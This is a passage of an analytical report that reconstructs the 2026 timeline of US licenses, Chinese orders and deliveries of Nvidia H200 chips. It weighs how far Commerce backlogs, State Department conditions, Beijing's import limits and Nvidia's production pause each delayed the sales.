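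"Approved" and "sold" can refer to BIS approving a license, a Chinese company placing an order, or Nvidia delivering the chips. These events need not happen in that order, since Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s before BIS had licensed any. News reports also sometimes use "approval" to mean the policy. Semafor's *Nvidia stops making China-bound AI chips* (2026) dates Washington's approval of the sales to January, when BIS issued its rule but Nvidia did not yet have a license it could use.

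### From the first licenses to the first deliveries

Neither BIS nor Nvidia appears to have published the date of the first license. As of 4 February, Nvidia had not accepted the terms for ByteDance. Later that month, it mentioned its first US approvals.

According to Bloomberg Government, David Peters testified on 24 February that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China. His testimony does not conflict with the account above. A company can hold a license for weeks before it sells anything, so the lack of sales does not show when the first license was issued.

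Nvidia had licenses by 17 March. Jensen Huang told reporters that day that the company had the necessary approvals from both governments and was restarting production for China, according to the letter that Senator Chris Coons's office released in May. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* adds that Huang told investors in March that Chinese customers had sent purchase orders.

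The House Foreign Affairs Committee's records do not narrow the date further. AsiaOne describes them as covering approvals from December 2025 through May 2026, without individual dates. BIS is unlikely to have approved any of these sales in December, before it had written the rule, so the period probably starts with the applications.

On 22 April, Lutnick told a Senate hearing, "We have not sold them chips as of yet." According to The Standard, he said Beijing had not let Chinese companies buy the chips because it wanted them to invest in domestic industry. Coons thought this contradicted Huang's claim to have both governments' approval. But Lutnick also testified that Commerce had licensed the chips, so he and Huang agreed about the American side. They could both have been right about the Chinese side if Beijing had approved some purchases in principle and then held them up. Each also had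 a motive for his account, since Huang wanted to reassure investors and Lutnick had reason to point to a delay his department hadn't caused.

BIS's tables of 11 May list the 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips it had approved for sale by then as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes. Three days later, Reuters reported that about ten Chinese firms could each buy up to 75,000 H200s but had received none. The Next Web's summary lists Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, along with distributors such as Lenovo and Foxconn. The licenses probably allowed fewer chips in total than the 750,000 The Next Web calculated for ten licenses of that size, because some were much smaller, such as BYD's for 4,000.

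The first official confirmation of shipments came on 14 July, when Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that "there have been minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne. He also called the quantity, which included shipments to Hong Kong, "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By then BIS had approved roughly $10 billion in licenses tied to the chip, according to Legis1. At the reported price of $27,000 each, that would buy about 370,000 H200s.

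In August, the Financial Times reported, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips in recent weeks. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* relays the report.

In November, Reuters reported a much larger number, about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong to enter mainland China. The report cited two unnamed people, and AsiaOne carried it on 6 November as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). According to Times of AI, The New York Times reported a day later that the United States had cleared about two dozen Chinese firms to buy or handle the chip. They included Baidu, BYD and Tesla's Shanghai company, each approved for tens of thousands of chips. If that is right, BYD's allowance had grown since May.

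| Date (2026) | License approved | Order placed | Chip delivered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 February | Nvidia has not accepted ByteDance's terms | Customers are holding back orders | None | Financial Times; Freifeld |
| 24 February | Nvidia speaks of first approvals this month | No sales | None | Bloomberg Government for sales |
| 17 March | Huang says both governments have approved | Purchase orders received this month | None reported | Office of Senator Chris Coons; The Next Web |
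| 22 April | Lutnick says Commerce has licensed the chips | Beijing is not letting companies buy | None | The Standard; Office of Senator Chris Coons |
| 11 May | 879,868 chips, including AMD's | Not recorded | None | EconoTimes |
| 14 May | About ten firms, up to 75,000 H200s each | On hold after Beijing's instructions | None | The Next Web |
| 14 July | About $10 billion in licenses | Not reported | "Very few" | Legis1; Quaggin |
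| 19 August | About ten firms by May | Nvidia's partners reopen orders | About 10,000 each to ByteDance and Tencent | Tom's Hardware |
| 6–7 November | About two dozen firms | Not reported | About 10,000 each to several firms; 600,000 waiting in Hong Kong | AsiaOne; Times of AI |

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on an earnings call that the company had stopped selling licensed Hopper chips to China, according to Stanciuc. Three days later, a spokesperson confirmed that shipments had stopped despite the approvals, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

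### The chips in Hong Kong

The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the record. In mid-July, Kessler described shipments to Hong Kong and the mainland as trivial, so nearly all of these chips would have had to arrive in less than four months.

Nvidia would also have needed licenses that BIS issued after 11 May. At least 300,000 of the chips approved by then were AMD's, which leaves no more than 579,868 for Nvidia. BIS may well have issued more licenses over the summer and autumn, since the reported number of cleared firms rose from about ten to about two dozen.

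Nvidia's revenue suggests that it sold far fewer chips than the reported stock in Hong Kong. H200 and related chips brought in $2.4 billion from China in the quarter Nvidia reported in November, according to Inquisitr. If all of that came from H200s at $27,000 each, Nvidia sold about 89,000 of them, or roughly a seventh of the reported stock. Nvidia may have moved most of the stock to Hong Kong without yet recording a sale, or the two sources may have overstated the amount. The company described its shipments as "limited".

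The chips' location matters more than their exact number for judging the American review, because an H200 that reached Hong Kong under a license had already passed the review and the laboratory test in the United States. The State Department's push for tougher terms could have delayed the chip's arrival in Hong Kong, but Beijing decided whether it could go on to the mainland.

### Beijing's limits on imports

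China's government was considering limits before BIS had licensed anything. After Trump's announcement in December, Chinese officials called in technology companies and began reviewing possible purchases, according to Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions*. In mid-January, as BIS made licenses possible, Chinese customs blocked the H200. The government gave some conditional approvals later that month but told companies to pause their orders. The Next Web links the pause to a review by the State Council, China's cabinet, aimed at reducing dependence on American chips.

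Chinese buyers therefore needed both BIS to license the export and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, to approve each purchase.

Beijing loosened this system slightly in the summer. The Information reported in July that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission to buy limited quantities for training AI models. According to AsiaOne's November report, Beijing wanted companies to favor Chinese processors for inference and might admit fewer than 200,000 chips in total. That is less than a quarter of the 850,000 H200s that CNAS estimated the American rule would allow.

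In August, the Financial Times reported that the United States was allowing each company up to 100,000 chips, up from the 75,000 reported in May. By November, Beijing had still not approved large imports, although small quantities were also entering China through intermediaries and indirect routes.

Weak demand probably doesn't explain the low deliveries. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, one person told Reuters. More expensive memory may explain some of the increase, but sellers could hardly have asked so much if few companies had wanted the chips.

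Chinese companies were also willing to buy other Nvidia products. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with American export rules. The cards' combined list price was over $35 billion, or nearly $12,000 each. Beijing could still have stopped the deliveries, but the orders make it unlikely that the companies had lost interest in American chips.

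The American conditions might have made Beijing more reluctant. Kessler said in July that Chinese buyers had to accept inspections of their data centers, which a government worried about dependence on foreign technology has good reason to dislike. Reuters' sources said in April that disagreements over terms in both countries had held up shipments. If State was behind the inspections, its push might have continued to delay shipments long after BIS issued the licenses.

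The timing suggests that the American conditions were not the main reason Beijing limited imports. Chinese customs blocked the H200 in January, before Lutnick publicly described the detailed terms. Beijing also wanted to protect the market for Chinese chips, regardless of those terms. The conditions may have made its policy easier to justify, but Beijing would probably have limited imports anyway.

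### The backlog at BIS

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported a different cause of delay inside the Commerce Department. It said BIS had lost dozens of experienced employees and that nearly 20% of its rulemaking and licensing staff had turned over within a year. The article cites more than 20 unnamed people, and TTNews carries it in full under the title *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

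At least 15 licensing officers had left, according to some of these people, and so had the director responsible for semiconductor licenses. BIS as a whole had 101 fewer employees than in 2024, a drop of 19%. Congress had given it a larger budget, but most of the new money was for enforcement.

The remaining staff also had less authority. Several people told Bloomberg that Kessler had insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license, although BIS handles more than a hundred a day and his predecessors rarely intervened in individual cases. He had a computer system built for these checks. They said Lutnick also often demanded the final word, and had delayed chip licenses and other matters.

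A person familiar with the bureau's operations called the account of Lutnick's role false and denied that tighter control had caused a backlog. The number of licenses BIS processed fell by about 25% in 2025, which this person attributed partly to a 43-day government shutdown and a 15% drop in applications.

That explanation fits the arithmetic. A 15% drop leaves 85% of the applications, and 43 days is about 12% of a year, which leaves 88% of the working time:

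0.85 × 0.88 = 0.75, a fall of 25%

The fit may be partly a coincidence. Companies may have filed fewer applications because of the shutdown, in which case the calculation counts the shutdown's effect twice. The calculation also does not account for a months-long suspension of license processing early in 2025, which Bloomberg's reporters confirmed from photos of a licensing officer's procedures.

The shutdown also cannot explain the long waits earlier that year, because it began only in October. In the first half of 2025, licenses to export older chips and advanced circuits to allies took 76 days on average, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group. The average for all BIS licenses in fiscal 2023 was 38 days. The two figures cover different goods, so the wait did not necessarily double. But former and current officials described similar delays in The Wire China's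 *Walling Off China* (2025), which reported in September that approvals had "ground to a halt" and left tens of thousands of applications unresolved.

The H20 is a closer comparison. After the administration decided in July 2025 to allow the chip again, a license backlog at Commerce stalled shipments of hundreds of thousands of processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export license backlog in 30 years*. The president's support did not prevent those delays, so it might not have prevented delays to the H200 either.

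However, BIS seems to have given the H200 priority. It referred the first applications within ten days of Trump's announcement, and the Financial Times' sources said on 3 February that Commerce had finished its analysis. Any delay after that is harder to blame on a shortage of analysts. The backlog could still have made BIS slower to draft conditions and answer Nvidia's objections, especially if Kessler and Lutnick wanted to approve the wording themselves.

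### When Kessler pressed for faster approvals

The dates help reconcile the claim that Kessler slowed licenses with The Information's report that he pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. Stanciuc summarized that report on the afternoon of 19 November 2026, so The Information published it that day or shortly before. Its sources described pressure "in recent months", which most naturally means the summer and autumn.

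Bloomberg's article came out seven months earlier and describes 2025 and the first months of 2026. Kessler may have changed his approach in between. He may also have slowed most licenses while hurrying a few, since an official who can stop any application can also speed up a favored one. Companies told Bloomberg that when they complained about delays, Kessler said to call him to get a license approved.

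The Information's report is therefore weak evidence about the first licenses. It may help explain how the number of cleared firms grew after May. By then Chinese import limits were holding back deliveries, so faster approvals in Washington would have added more chips to the stock in Hong Kong than to those in use on the mainland.

### The pause in production

Nvidia could also have delayed deliveries by halting production of H200s for China, which the Financial Times reported in early March. Semafor's summary, published on 5 March, attributes the halt to months of uncertainty over both American export controls and Beijing's push for self-sufficiency. Huang announced on 17 March that production was restarting, less than two weeks after the halt was reported. The pause may have been longer, because Nvidia could have stopped work before the newspaper found out.

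The review probably contributed to that decision, since Nvidia could use the factory capacity for newer products while it waited. The Next Web cites a January report that Nvidia was asking Chinese customers for full payment in advance. This protected Nvidia if Beijing canceled an order, but it made ordering riskier for customers who did not yet know whether BIS would license the sale or on what conditions.

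The pause probably did not delay any deliveries in the following months. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock in December 2025, and the Financial Times put the stock at about 500,000 in August, most of it built for Chinese customers. Even if ten companies had each received 10,000 chips by November, they would have used only a seventh of the December stock. A longer pause could have mattered if Beijing had suddenly opened its market, but Beijing never did.

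### What would have happened without State's push

Without the State Department's objections, Nvidia would still have had to wait the five weeks from Trump's announcement to 15 January, when the BIS rule took effect.

Even if the State Department had not asked for tougher conditions, the licenses would still have had some, because the January rule required checks on customers and the departments of Defense and Energy could ask for more. Nvidia might have objected to Commerce's own draft.

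The ByteDance license gives the most direct estimate of the delay. The government told Nvidia in about the third week of January that it would approve the sale, according to Freifeld's source. If Nvidia could have accepted the terms immediately, BIS could presumably have issued a usable license around 21 January. Nvidia had not accepted them two weeks later, on 4 February, but it had American approvals by 17 March, almost eight weeks after the offer. The negotiation therefore delayed the license by two to eight weeks, assuming that those approvals included ByteDance's.

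The lower half of this range is more likely. Nvidia spoke of its first approvals in February, and even an approval on the last day of that month would have come about five and a half weeks after the offer. But Nvidia may have been describing a different customer's license, so the full range is the safer estimate.

To compare the H200 licenses with the time BIS normally took, the table below adds the two average processing times to three possible filing dates. The first date is the approximate filing date for an application that BIS referred on 18 December after using its full nine days.

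| Filing date | After 38 days (2023 average) | After 76 days (2025 average for chips to allies) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 December | 16 January | 23 February |
| 19 December | 26 January | 5 March |
| 15 January | 22 February | 1 April |

On these averages, an ordinary review could have ended between mid-January and the start of April. The first H200 licenses came within that period. They were slow by 2023 standards but not by 2025 standards, and a sale of advanced chips to China is likely to take longer to review than a sale of older chips to Britain or Japan. The timing alone does not show that State delayed the licenses.

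State could thus have delayed the licenses by anywhere from nothing to about eight weeks. It added no delay if Commerce and Nvidia would have needed the same time to agree on terms by themselves. For the delay to have been eight weeks, Nvidia would have had to accept Commerce's original terms at once, and every later disagreement would have had to come from State's demands. A delay of a few weeks seems most plausible, because Lutnick testified that Commerce had worked out the detailed terms with State, and Nvidia was resisting terms in the same period. This estimate rests heavily on Freifeld's one unnamed source for the January offer.

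The range covers only the first licenses, and some customers may have waited longer. The House committee's records show only that BIS had approved their purchases by 11 May, almost 16 weeks after the offer on ByteDance. Nvidia's spokesman John Rizzo said in November that the review and licensing process "spanned more than half a year". He was probably counting the whole series of applications, which continued into the summer. He cannot have meant the time to the first license, because Huang and Lutnick had both confirmed approvals before half a year had passed.

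### Weeks without a license and months without chips

The wait for the chips had several causes, and the dates make it possible to separate them roughly.

| Period | Length | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| 8 December to 15 January | 5 weeks | The rule allowing case-by-case review |
| 15 January to between 4 February and 17 March | 3 to 9 weeks | An American license, and for part of the time Beijing's permission |
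| 17 March to 14 July | 17 weeks | Mainly Beijing's permission |
| 14 July to 17 November | 18 weeks | Beijing's permission for more than small quantities |

Sales thus lacked an American license for three to nine weeks after the rule took effect. The American review was the only obstacle for even less time, because Chinese customs were also blocking the H200 in mid-January. If Beijing's conditional approvals later that month would have let chips in, the review alone held up those sales for at most about seven weeks. If the approvals came with conditions that companies could not yet meet, the review may never have been the only obstacle.

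By contrast, at least 17 weeks passed between Huang's announcement that Nvidia had its approvals and the first official confirmation of shipments, and Kessler called the quantity trivial. Testing, shipping and importing the chips through the United States would have taken some of this time, and not every customer had a license by March. But those steps cannot explain why 600,000 chips, or even a much smaller number, were waiting in Hong Kong in November. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, told CNBC that sales were limited because Beijing had not authorized imports, according to Inquisitr.

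If BIS had issued ByteDance's license in January, Nvidia might have delivered chips from its existing stock soon after Beijing gave its conditional approvals. Beijing later told companies to pause their orders, and the opportunity may have passed. If so, a few weeks of negotiation in Washington could have cost Nvidia several months of sales.

This is possible only if Beijing was willing to admit large quantities in January or February and changed its mind soon afterwards. The record suggests a steadier policy, from the H20 boycott of 2025 to the small quantities of H200s that Beijing admitted from the summer of 2026. An earlier license would probably have brought a few thousand or tens of thousands of chips into China sooner, with little effect on the total by November.
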